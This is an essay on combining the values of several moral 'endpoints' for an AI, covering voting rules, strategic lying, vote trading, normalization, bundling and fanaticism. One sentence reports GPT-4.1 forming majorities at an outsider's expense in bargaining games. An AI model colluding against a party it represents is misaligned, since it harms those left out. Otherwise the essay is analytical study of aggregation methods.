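Allowing lotteries helps a little. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of rules in which a single voter's ranking determines the result and rules in which only two options can win, as *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains. For example, an AI could draw two of the four futures at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the four-endpoint example, B, the shared future, would win 50% of the time, C 33%, A 17% and D never. Nobody could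 gain by lying, because with two options an honest vote is always best. But B would have only a 50% chance even if every endpoint ranked it first.

If we also require unanimity, meaning that an option everyone ranks first must win for certain, Gibbard's result leaves only random dictatorship, according to *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026). The voters' chances of being drawn may be unequal, so drawing an endpoint by weight qualifies. The result assumes rankings without ties. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof. Ties are likely among whole futures, since E2 would be indifferent between any two that contain the same amount of happiness.

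### Lying under the Borda count

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that delegates can gain by lying for some sets of rankings, but not for all. In the original four-endpoint example, no endpoint's delegates can gain by misreporting on their own under the Borda count. They can gain in the version where E1 has 51 runs, E2 has 29, E3 has 19 and E4 has one. On honest rankings, B beats A, the human future, by 136 points to 44. If E1's delegates report A, D, B, C instead of A, B, D, C, each gives B two points fewer. B then drops by 102 points to 34, and A wins with 44. E1 gains because it scores A at 10 and B at 3.

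A is the worst result for E2's delegates, so they can respond by moving B to the top of their ballots. The table shows the winner for several combinations of ballots when the delegates of E3 and E4 vote honestly.

| E1's ballots | E2 votes honestly (C, B, D, A) | E2 reports B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C (honest) | B | B |
| A, D, B, C | A | B |
| A, D, C, B | C | A |

None of the six combinations is stable, because in each one either E1's or E2's delegates could get a better result by switching to another ballot in the table. If the delegates kept revising their ballots in response to one another, the winner could depend on when the AI stopped them.

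Rules that use numbers have the same weakness. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that unless one endpoint is a dictator, no way of normalizing scores that leads to Pareto-optimal results is immune to lying. In the original example, C, the happy future, wins under range normalization with a total of 0.57 to B's 0.47. E3's delegates would prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, to C, which is worth 9. If they claim that C is worth 0 to them, C's total falls to 0.35 and B wins. But E1's delegates can then claim that B is worth 0 to them instead of 3. This reduces B's total to about 0.35, and A wins with 0.42, although A is worth only 1 to E3's delegates.

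### How trading votes can hurt everyone

Suppose three equally weighted endpoints have one delegate each, and each delegate proposes one motion. Each endpoint gains 5 if its own delegate's motion passes and loses 4 for each other motion that passes. If the delegates vote honestly, every motion fails by two votes to one. The first two delegates can do better by supporting each other's motions.

| What the delegates do | First endpoint | Second endpoint | Third endpoint |
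|---|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly, so no motion passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second trade, so their two motions pass | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Every pair trades, so all three motions pass | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The last row is worse than the first on every endpoint's scale, so we can criticize it without comparing the scales to each other.

Under majority rule, the delegates can't get from the second row to the third by making another trade. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) explains that a trade is worthwhile only if each side gives up a vote that changes a result. Once the first two delegates have a binding deal, their motions have majorities, so the third delegate has nothing to offer either of them. All three motions would pass if the pairs made their deals at the same time, each unaware of the others.

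The moral parliament that Newberry and Ord favour is more exposed to vote trading, because its delegates believe that each motion's chance of passing equals its share of the votes, so every vote has some effect. If delegates vote honestly, each motion has a one-third chance, and the three together are worth −1 to each endpoint. Any trade raises two motions' chances by a third, so each partner gains 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3 and the outsider loses 8/3. The second and third trades therefore benefit their partners as much as the first, and all three motions end up with unanimous support. The delegates could avoid this by agreeing to oppose every motion, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement and vote for its own.

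Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) showed how trades that benefit both partners can leave everyone worse off. Casella and Macé retell an example from that paper, with three voters and six motions, in which this happens even under majority rule with one binding trade at a time. If everyone votes honestly, all six motions pass and each voter scores 2. In each trade, two voters each agree to vote against a motion that the other strongly dislikes, and both motions fail. The partners gain 2 each and the outsider loses 6. The three voters' scores are −4, 4 and 4 after the first trade, −2, 6 and −2 after the second, and 0 each after the third.

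Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox occurs even when each motion requires unanimity. Their paper is a follow-up with the same main title, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*.

If promises aren't binding, the trading may never end. In the three-motion case, the third delegate can break up the deal between the first two by offering to support the first delegate's motion in return for a vote against the second's. The scores are then 5, −4 and −4. The second and third delegates would rather vote down the first delegate's motion too, which returns everyone to 0. The first two can then start trading again.

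Casella and Macé report that if trades are binding and groups of any size can make them, some sequence of trades always reaches a stable result that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other result is better for someone and worse for nobody. But the proof covers only voters who consider just the immediate effect of each trade. If voters look ahead, there may be no stable result that trading can reach. Delegates that reason well about one another's future moves may therefore be harder to manage than short-sighted ones.

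Language models can also form majorities at an outsider's expense, as GPT-4.1 did in Ali's bargaining games. Those games show the harm to outsiders but not the full paradox, because the representatives voted on whole plans rather than trading votes across motions.

Trading helps when the partners care more about what they get than about what they give up, and outsiders lose little. Suppose two endpoints would each gain 5 from their own motion and lose 1 from the other's, while the third endpoint doesn't care about either. A trade then gives each partner a net gain of 4, and the third loses nothing. In the three-motion case, if each endpoint gained 9 from its own motion instead of 5, passing all three would leave everyone ahead by 1, but a deal between only two delegates would still leave the third worse off by 8. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial and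 that the danger came from systematic trading.

### Strategic theories in a trolley problem

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained small neural networks to vote strategically on behalf of moral theories in simple grid worlds. The networks were much simpler than today's language models, but the failures Ecoffet and Lehman found came largely from the voting rules.

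In Nash voting, which is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, each theory has a budget of votes for the whole task. At every step, it can spend votes for or against each available action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns by trial and error to spend its budget in the way that best serves its values.

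In the first task, a trolley will hit a number of people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track, because both theories used all their votes when there was no later decision to save them for. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed, the theories saved some votes if the first problem's stakes were low, so the number of people affected the outcome.

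A second task added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. These actions scored −1, −2 and minus the number of people on the main track under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting the trolley was the compromise, since it avoided the worst result for both theories when more than two people were on the main track. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the theory with slightly more credence could always outvote the other. Networks trained without knowing which theory they would face sometimes reached the compromise.

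Ecoffet and Lehman used this result to distinguish tactical voting, which exploits knowledge of the other voters, from strategic voting in a narrower sense, which exploits only knowledge of the rule. They then removed both by forcing each theory to vote according to its true scores, normalized by their variance over the situations the agent meets. This method, called variance voting, chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. It failed in a task with a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would choose that action, but including it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The cause was the same as with Abdullah's migraine research. Including the action did not affect Nash voting.

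In another task, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. A standard learning method led each theory to judge the lie as if that theory would control the next step. Utilitarianism voted strongly for lying but often lost the vote on pushing, and then the lie did no good. Training the theories to predict the decisions the vote would produce, instead of the ones they preferred, solved this.

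Nash voting was also often unstable during training. When the agent faced the task with the compromise twice in a row, Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether any stable result existed.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to forbid deals. In the three-motion case this keeps every endpoint at 0, but it also prevents harmless trades and stops a small endpoint from giving way on most issues to win the one it cares about most. An agenda setter could also still combine the motions. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia on agenda setters who split motions into parts and bundle the parts into bills. Here, the agenda setter could propose one bill for each pair of endpoints, containing half of each one's motion. Each bill would be worth 0.5 to those two endpoints and −4 to the third. All three bills would pass without any deal between delegates, and every endpoint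 would lose 3.

Sealed votes make tactical voting harder if delegates don't know one another's preferences. If the ballots also stay secret afterwards, nobody can check whether a partner kept a promise, so vote trading becomes unreliable. The same secrecy makes good compromises unreliable when they need binding promises, such as the deal to support the improved version of B. Variance normalization suits sealed votes because, under certain assumptions, a voter who knows nothing about the others has no reason to distort its scores. Delegates built on the same model may know too much about one another to meet that condition.

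Vote budgets let delegates express strength of preference without trading. Under storable votes, each delegate gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several motions. Casella and Macé report that, in large groups, a version of this produces higher expected welfare than majority voting if neither side of a motion is expected to have more supporters or stronger preferences. But if each of the three delegates has three votes and puts them all on its own motion, all three motions pass and everyone loses 3, and no delegate can do better by changing only its own votes.

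In quadratic voting, casting two votes on a motion takes four credits and casting three takes nine, which discourages delegates from putting everything on one motion. But delegates can save credits by colluding. Casella and Macé describe two voters who agree on two issues but differ in which one matters more to them. Acting alone, each would spend four credits to cast two votes on their more important issue. If each instead spends one credit on each issue, both issues still get two votes, and each voter saves two credits.

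Splitting a theory has a similar effect if its budget depends on its credence. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Splitting deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each gives them a combined 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, enough to win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

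The delegates could also settle all the motions in one omnibus bargain, with a guarantee that no endpoint is left worse off than if nothing passed. In the three-motion case, each motion that passes gives one endpoint 5 and takes a total of 8 from the other two. Any package therefore lowers the combined total, so at least one endpoint would lose and nothing passes. The guarantee is essential because under majority rule the first two delegates would propose a package of their own two motions. The drawback is that the delegates must consider every decision and its alternatives at once.

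Under random dictatorship, a delegate acting alone has no reason to lie. But without deals, the rule can never select a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even one that is almost perfect for everyone. Allowing deals solves this but also allows the trades that hurt everyone in the three-motion case.

The draw itself must be impossible to rig. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) proposes that each voter submit a whole number along with a ballot. The numbers are added up and divided by the number of voters, and the remainder determines whose favourite wins. This mechanism is no longer strategy-proof, but it has an equilibrium in which everyone votes honestly and at least two voters choose their numbers at random.

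Repeating the lottery adds another danger. If a theory with 0.1% of the credence favours a disastrous action, and an AI draws a theory separately for each of 1,000 decisions, that action has about a 63% chance of happening at least once. The AI could instead draw once and follow that theory in every later decision, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it would then seem to need a new draw whenever its credences changed.

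## Deciding everything at once or case by case

Holding one lottery for all decisions has different effects from holding a new one for each decision. The results of most other rules for combining endpoints also depend on how the AI groups its decisions, even if the endpoints and their weights stay the same.

### Two choices, separately or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a common-sense moral view. The table lists each combination's score under utilitarianism first and under the common-sense view second.

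| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny uses the Nash solution, with each view's worst outcome as the fallback. If she makes the choices one at a time, the Nash solution to each is a fair coin toss, because the views rank its two options in opposite order. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each view's expected score is 0. If she treats the two choices as one decision with four options, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund extinction work, which scores 9 on both views.

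The combined decision is better because each view has 19 times as much at stake in one choice as in the other, and this difference is visible only when both choices are considered together.

Decision theorists call a description of a single choice a small world and a description of many choices a grand world. A grand world covering everything Jenny will ever decide is the most accurate description, but nobody could use it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore want a rule to give the same answer for many different smaller descriptions, but the Nash solution doesn't.

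Adding up scores on a fixed scale gives the same result whether the choices are made together or separately, provided that the value of one doesn't depend on the other. With the scores in the table, letting the two die lowers the utilitarian view's score by 1 and raises the common-sense view's by 19, whatever happens to the money. Jenny can therefore settle each choice separately and still reach the outcome that scores 9 on both views.

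Timing matters in a similar way. Suppose a coin toss will determine which of the two choices Jenny faces. If the views bargain before the toss, each will give way on the choice it cares less about, and each gains 4.5 more than it would by bargaining afterwards. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must maximize a weighted sum if it satisfies a linearity condition, which can be read as requiring the same result whether the rule is applied before or after uncertainty is resolved. Sensitivity to timing is therefore not unique to the Nash solution.

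### Narrow and broad normalization

Adding scores leads to the same choices whether decisions are bundled or made separately only if the scale stays fixed. Narrow normalization rescales the endpoints' scores for each decision, using only the options available in that decision. Broad normalization sets the scale once, using all the decisions one might face.

Under narrow normalization, deciding in two steps can change the winner. In the four-endpoint example, range normalization over all four futures selects C, the happy future, which scores 0.57 against 0.47 for B, the shared future. But if the AI first rules out A, the human future, and then normalizes again over the remaining three, B wins by 0.72 to 0.57. This happens because E1's scores now run only from 0 to 3, so its preference for B over C counts more than three times as much as before.

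Narrow normalization can also produce cycles across decisions, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their example has three theories and three options:

| Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method makes the gap between them equal for all the theories, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. An AI that started with X would pay a little to exchange it for Y, then for Z, then for X again, leaving it with the same option and less money. If the scale stayed fixed as in the table, the AI would always rank Z first, Y second and X last.

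Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think differences in stakes are an even more important reason to prefer broad normalization. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method treats the choice as equally important to both. If Jenny's credence in utilitarianism rose to 51%, such a method would have her kill one person and fund extinction work, the outcome that the common-sense view considers worst.

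Broad normalization is hard to apply because it requires a prior over all the decisions one might face. To evaluate a real option, one must know roughly where it falls among all possible options, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people often won't know. They reply that they are defining the correct choice, not offering a practical procedure, but a designer needs a procedure the AI can carry out.

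Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep the prior fixed because otherwise someone could choose an option knowing they would later wish they had chosen another. Gustafsson objects that what one should do now shouldn't depend on probabilities one held in the past. The objection seems weaker for an AI whose designer published the prior in advance, but the designer would still have to justify that prior.

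### A plan that every theory ranks lower

The rule of following the most credible theory requires no common scale, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued in *In defence of my favourite theory* that it gives consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later rejected the rule because of cases like the following.

Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories and are about to learn of an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which one. You will then choose between a compromise, worth 4 according to both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 according to the theory the argument favours and 1 according to the other.

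Following the favourite theory selects the partisan option either way. The Borda count, narrow range and variance normalization, and the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right do the same, because with two options and two theories they all follow the theory with more credence.

Before the argument arrives, there is a 60% chance that it will favour the first theory if that theory is true, so this plan's expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the second theory. Always choosing the compromise would score 4 on both theories.

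This result doesn't depend on comparing units across theories. If we multiply all the second theory's scores by 1,000, the compromise still scores higher on that theory, by 4,000 to 3,400. But each theory's own scores must be comparable across the two situations, because the 5 and the 1 never occur in the same situation. If a theory only ranks outcomes, its ranking doesn't determine whether a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst is better than the middle outcome for certain. The argument is therefore weaker against using the Borda count to combine ordinal endpoints, which is the use MacAskill and colleagues recommend.

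The new argument also determines which options are available, which may seem contrived. Gustafsson removes this feature in a second case, where a separate coin toss determines which theory the partisan option benefits. That option is now worth 7 to the theory it benefits and 1 to the other, while the compromise is worth 6 to both. The same rules select the partisan option whenever it benefits the more credible theory. This plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 to each theory, again less than the compromise's 6.

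Any fixed exchange rate between the theories avoids the problem. In the first case, the AI would choose the partisan option that favours the first theory only if a unit of the second theory was worth less than half a unit of the first. It would choose the one that favours the second theory only if a unit of the second was worth more than two units of the first. No single rate meets both conditions, so the AI never follows the bad plan.

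Gustafsson concludes that adding scores at a fixed rate might be the best approach even if the rate is arbitrary. But an arbitrary rate can favour one theory. If a unit on the second theory counts for a tenth of a unit on the first, the resulting plan scores 4.6 on the first theory and only 2.8 on the second.

Another remedy is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it. Gustafsson objects that this ignores new moral evidence and arbitrarily gives one moment a special status. Both objections are strong if endpoints are evidence, but if they are parties to an agreement, the moment they make it does have a special status, as it does for people who sign a contract.

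### How often a moral parliament should sit

A moral parliament could meet to decide on one dinner, on all future dinners, or on everything a person will ever do. Newberry and Ord see a dilemma here. If the parliament decides case by case, it can choose a sequence of actions that is worse than another according to every theory. Deciding everything at once avoids this but is too complex to give practical guidance.

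Bad sequences can arise even if every delegate votes honestly and no credence changes. Suppose three endpoints have equal weight and the parliament considers three motions. Each motion is worth 1 to two endpoints and −5 to the third, and a different endpoint loses each time. In separate sittings, every motion passes by two votes to one, and every endpoint ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. In an omnibus sitting, all three endpoints would prefer to reject the package.

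The number of possible packages doubles with each yes-or-no motion, so twenty motions give about a million packages and forty give about a trillion, not counting decisions that nobody has foreseen. Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. This is reasonable advice for a person, but it gives an AI no definite rule for which decisions to group together.

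Taking turns may avoid some of the complexity. *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) studies a method in which participants take turns deciding one issue at a time. In Jenny's case, the utilitarian view would decide where the money goes and the common-sense view would decide about the killing, which gives both of them 9 without anyone comparing packages. The paper also judges fairness over all the issues together. With *n* participants, each one's proportional share is 1/*n* of what it would get if it decided every issue. If we measure each view's gains from its worst result on each choice, both of Jenny's views have a proportional share of 10. Tossing a coin for each choice gives each view an expected 10, while taking turns gives each 19.

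### A charter or repeated consultation

A designer could have the AI combine the extrapolated endpoints once, producing a charter that governs everything it does later. The charter could be a detailed plan or a single value function (a formula that scores any option). Alternatively, the AI could consult the endpoints again for each decision.

A value function provides much of the benefit of an omnibus agreement without listing every future decision. It records a rate for each endpoint, and for each decision the AI multiplies the endpoints' scores by their rates and adds the results. Bargaining can set these rates. At the Nash solution, an endpoint's rate is its weight divided by its gain over the fallback. Both of Jenny's views gain 19, so their rates are equal, and adding their scores at those rates leads to the agreed outcome even if she makes the choices separately. If the bargain is a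 lottery, its options have equal totals at these rates, so the charter must also record the result of the draw.

New options are easier to handle if the charter contains rates rather than a chosen future. Suppose the AI has fixed its rates by range normalization over the original four futures, and someone then discovers the improved version of B from the bargaining discussion. It scores about 0.64, which beats C's 0.57. Under a charter that said only "choose C", the AI would miss it. However, if the AI later found a future that E2 scored at 100, E2 could outweigh everyone else, because its rate was based on scores between 0 and 10. Recalculating the rates would prevent this, but recalculating them whenever the options change is narrow normalization again.

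Whether to change the weights when new runs arrive depends on what the endpoints represent. A case that Gustafsson uses for another purpose shows the difference. Two endpoints have equal weights and comparable scores. The next batch of runs will raise the weight of one of them to 0.75, and each is equally likely to be the one favoured. The AI will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 to the favoured endpoint and 1 to the other, while the second is worth 2 to the favoured endpoint and 6 to the other. With updated weights, the first option wins by 4 to 3.

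If the runs are evidence, this is the right result. The correct endpoint has a 75% chance of being favoured, so by its standards updating is worth 4 and always choosing the second option is worth 3. If the endpoints are parties, each has only an even chance of being favoured. Updating is then worth 3 to each, and keeping the original weights, which leads to the second option, is worth 4, so both would prefer a charter with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) finds something similar for an AI that serves several people. If they have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their values, but if their beliefs differ, the weights can shift over time.

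Consulting the endpoints case by case lets the AI take account of circumstances that a charter didn't anticipate. Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. The robot has too little time to predict the blockade reliably, so one of their methods lowers utilitarianism's weight from 0.6 to 0.13 for the insulin option but not for the other. As in their earlier example, using different weights for different options can make the robot choose the one that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil explain this reversal by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A designer can prevent it by using the same weights for all the options in a decision.

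Weights that vary between decisions can still leave every endpoint worse off. Suppose two endpoints have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in one decision, and the AI accepts a proposal worth 1 to the first and −1.2 to the second. In the next decision the weights are reversed, and it accepts a proposal worth −1.2 to the first and 1 to the second. Both proposals have positive weighted totals, but together they leave each endpoint 0.2 worse off.

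### Testing for dependence on bundling

A designer can look for these effects before the AI makes any real decisions. One test is to invent a set of decisions, score every outcome on each endpoint's own scale, and apply the rule to the decisions separately, in pairs and all together. The rule fails if a different sequence of choices would have scored better on every scale, which the designer can check without comparing the scales. Jenny's two coin tosses would fail this test because each view could have scored 9 instead of 0.

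The audit for near-duplicates, which removes each option in turn, would also reveal the switch from C to B under range normalization. Offering the AI a series of exchanges between pairs of options would reveal cycles.

To test the effect of later runs, the designer can divide existing runs into batches, have the AI make some decisions after each batch, and compare the results with those of two charters, one based on the first batch and one based on all the runs. If the rule uses broad normalization, the designer can repeat the tests with several plausible priors to see whether the winner depends on the prior. A change of winner is a reason to delay an irreversible decision, such as the choice between the four futures, if the AI can safely wait.

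## Endpoints with little support and extreme claims

A rule can give the same answer however the AI groups its decisions and still let an endpoint reached in one run in a hundred determine which future is chosen. Adding up the endpoints' scores at face value does this. E4's score of a million for D, the long shot, makes D win, and D would still win if only one run in 200,000 reached E4.

A rule is fanatical if an endpoint with very little weight can decide the outcome when the stakes are large enough according to that endpoint. Most people find this absurd in simple cases, but fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that looks absurd.

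### A lie and ten quintillion insects

MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist view on which no consequences can justify a lie. If we represent the absolutist view by treating lies as infinitely bad, Doug must let the ten people die, however small his credence in that view.

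Finite values can produce the same result. Suppose Doug has only 0.0001% credence in a near-absolutist view that agrees with utilitarianism about the value of a life but holds that a lie is as bad as 20 million deaths. A millionth of 20 million deaths is 20 deaths, which outweighs the ten lives, so Doug must follow a view that he thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

Infinite stakes create another problem. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both of his options then have some chance of being infinitely bad, so adding up the scores gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises for uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They also suggest treating absolutism as a view that only ranks options, so that the Borda count applies and the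 infinity disappears.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. That is enough to make up for her low credence that they can suffer, so she devotes almost all her time and money to a project she is almost sure is worthless.

Whether insects are sentient is at least partly a question of fact, so an AI could study it before combining any endpoints. Such research wouldn't help Doug, who is unsure how wrong it is to lie.

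### What one run achieves under each rule

The table shows how much influence E4's single run has under the main rules. The bargaining rows use each endpoint's worst outcome as the fallback and allow lotteries.

| Rule | Effect of E4's one run |
|---|---|
| Adding scores at face value | D wins |
| Plurality, Borda and Condorcet methods | 1% of the votes, too few to change the winner |
| Variance normalization | Adds about 0.017 to D's total |
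| Random dictator | D has a 1% chance |
| Nash solution | D has about a 1.2% chance |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | D has a 35% chance |
| Dividing resources | E4 controls 1% of them |

Variance normalization limits E4's influence because one option out of four can be at most √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the mean. With a weight of 0.01, E4 can therefore add at most 0.017 to D's total, even if E4's raw score for D is a trillion. But this limit depends on D's share of the option space. If that share were one ten-thousandth instead of a quarter, D could be about 100 standard deviations above E4's mean, and E4 could add about 1 to D's total.

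Lotteries raise the different question of whether a 1% chance of D is acceptable when E1 and E2 rank D third and E3 ranks it last. Compared with getting B, the shared future, for certain, a 1% chance of getting D instead lowers the expected score by 0.02 for E1 and E2 and by 0.1 for E3, each on its own scale. That seems a small loss for giving one person in a hundred some influence, but D at least leaves a modest population alive. If E4 favoured the extinction of all minds, and E1 scored extinction at −10,000, the same 1% chance would lower E1's expected score by about 100, ten times the gap between its best and worst futures in the original example.

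A lottery limits the probability that a rare endpoint is chosen, but not the harm if it is. The probabilities of rare endpoints also add up. Ten endpoints with a 1% chance each, all favouring futures that nearly all the others rate as terrible, would create a 10% chance of disaster.

### When bargaining follows the smaller side

The Nash solution gives E4 so little in the table because of the fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a theory can't gain power just by assigning larger stakes, because the solution needs no common scale. But the solution can still follow a theory with very little weight if a breakdown would be much worse for the other side.

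Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the exact condition for two theories and two options. Suppose the large theory, with weight *w*₁, prefers X, and the small theory, with weight *w*₂, prefers Y. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores for the fallback, the Nash solution is Y for certain when

*w*₂/*w*₁ > (*u*₁(X) − *u*₁(Y))/(*u*₁(Y) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(Y) − *d*₂)/(*u*₂(Y) − *u*₂(X)).

Suppose the weights are 99% and 1%, and each theory scores its own option at 1 and the other at 0. The left side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. If the fallback is worth −200 to the large theory and −0.5 to the small one, the right side is 1/200 × 1.5 = 0.0075, which is smaller, so Y wins outright. Y already gives the large theory a gain of 200 over the fallback, and X would increase that gain by only half a percent. For the small theory, choosing Y over X triples the gain, from 0.5 to 1.5.

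If the fallback is worth −100 to the large theory instead, the right side rises to 0.015. The solution then changes from selecting Y outright to a lottery that still gives Y a 51.5% chance.

The same thing can happen in the four-endpoint example. Suppose failure to agree leads to a collapse that E1, E2 and E3 each score at −500 and E4 scores at 0. The Nash solution is then to choose D with certainty, although 99 of the 100 runs rank it third or last.

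A small theory can also gain influence if the fallback scores well on it. In the two-option case, if the fallback were worth 0.5 on the small theory, any agreement would have to be worth at least 0.5 on it too, so Y would need at least a 50% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than adding scores does but isn't immune to it. They are unsure whether their condition holds in realistic cases, because nobody has settled what the fallback should be.

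### Values without an upper limit

Normalization can also fail in the opposite way, by removing the influence of an endpoint that has a lot of support. Under E2, the value of a future is its total happiness, which may have no upper limit. Suppose the designer measures E2's spread over all possible futures. Two thirds of them contain 2 units of happiness, two ninths contain 4, two twenty-sevenths contain 8, and so on, with each level having twice as much happiness as the one before and being a third as common.

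The average is 4 units, but the variance is infinite. Each level's squared value is four times the previous level's, while its share is only a third of the previous level's, so the contributions to the variance keep growing. Dividing E2's scores by an infinite standard deviation reduces every finite gap between them to zero. E2 would then not affect the choice between A and C, even though it has 35% of the runs.

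The designer could stop the list at some level, but the result would depend on which level. Moving the cutoff from the 20th level to the 40th raises the standard deviation from about 50 to about 890, so E2's preferences count for an eighteenth as much. Range normalization fails in more cases, since any unlimited scale has an infinite range. Normalizing over only the options in the current decision keeps the numbers finite, but brings back the cycles and reversals of narrow normalization.

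Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that normalization avoids fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. He thinks avoiding fanaticism does not justify this insensitivity.

### Cut-offs, ceilings and vetoes

The most direct remedy is to ignore endpoints whose weight falls below some threshold, but an endpoint's weight depends on how the designer groups the runs. Suppose three runs end at E4 and the threshold is 2%. The three runs count if they form one endpoint, but not if they differ slightly and the designer treats them as three. E1 would also be ignored if its 40 runs ended at 40 slightly different versions of the same outlook and the designer counted each one separately. Grouping can also increase an endpoint's weight, as when giving each distinct endpoint one vote raised E4's weight to 25%.

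A more careful cut-off comes from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act ethically. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two burning rooms. The first contains a collapsed person, and the second has a 50% chance of containing four people. Under utilitarianism, which has 99% of the weight, going to the first room scores −2 and going to the second scores −1. Under a deontological view with the other 1%, the scores are −1,000 and −10,000. The weighted totals are about −12 and −101, so the robot goes to the first room, which is the better choice only under the view with 1% of the weight.

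They then define degrees of fanaticism. A rule is fanatical at level *k* if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a total weight of at most *k* that alone determine the ranking. They prove that adding weighted scores is fanatical at every level, however small. So is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. E4's million doesn't affect maximin's choice, but a theory with almost no weight can rule out an option by scoring it low enough.

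Their first alternative is a trimmed mean. For each option, it drops the theories with the highest and lowest scores, up to a total weight of *k* at each end, and adds up the rest. Theories can then take over in this way only if their total weight is more than *k*. With a 10% cut-off, the robot ignores the deontological view and goes to the second room. In the four-endpoint example, taking the scores at face value, D's total falls from about 10,000 to 0.75, and C, the happy future, wins with 5.68.

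The grouping problem remains in a milder form, because this method drops only whole theories. Suppose 12% of the runs scored D at 50. With a 10% cut-off, those runs would add 6 to D's total if they were grouped as one endpoint, 3 if they were grouped as two equal endpoints, and 1 if they were grouped as twelve. Removing exactly 10% of the weight, splitting an endpoint if necessary, would make them add 1 however they were grouped.

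Their second alternative chooses the option with the highest weighted median score. It is not fanatical at any level below one half, but once one theory has more than half the weight, it ignores all the others, whatever the stakes. Szabo and colleagues therefore think a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise.

A cut-off can also interact with other adjustments. In Szabo and Modgil's hospital example, utilitarianism's weight falls to 0.13 for the insulin option, so a 15% cut-off would remove utilitarianism, the majority's theory, from the assessment of that option.

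Another remedy is to put a ceiling on scores. Baker considers replacing each score *x* with 100 × tanh(*x*/100), a curve that hardly changes small scores and levels off at 100. E4's score of a million becomes 100, D's total is 1.75, and C wins with 5.66. But if the curve levels off at 1,000, D wins with 10.75. A ceiling can also hide real differences. In one of Baker's examples, a theory with 49% credence scores its favoured option 100,000 above the alternative, and a theory with 51% scores the alternative 10,000 higher. After the adjustment both gaps are 100, so the second theory wins although its original gap was a tenth as large.

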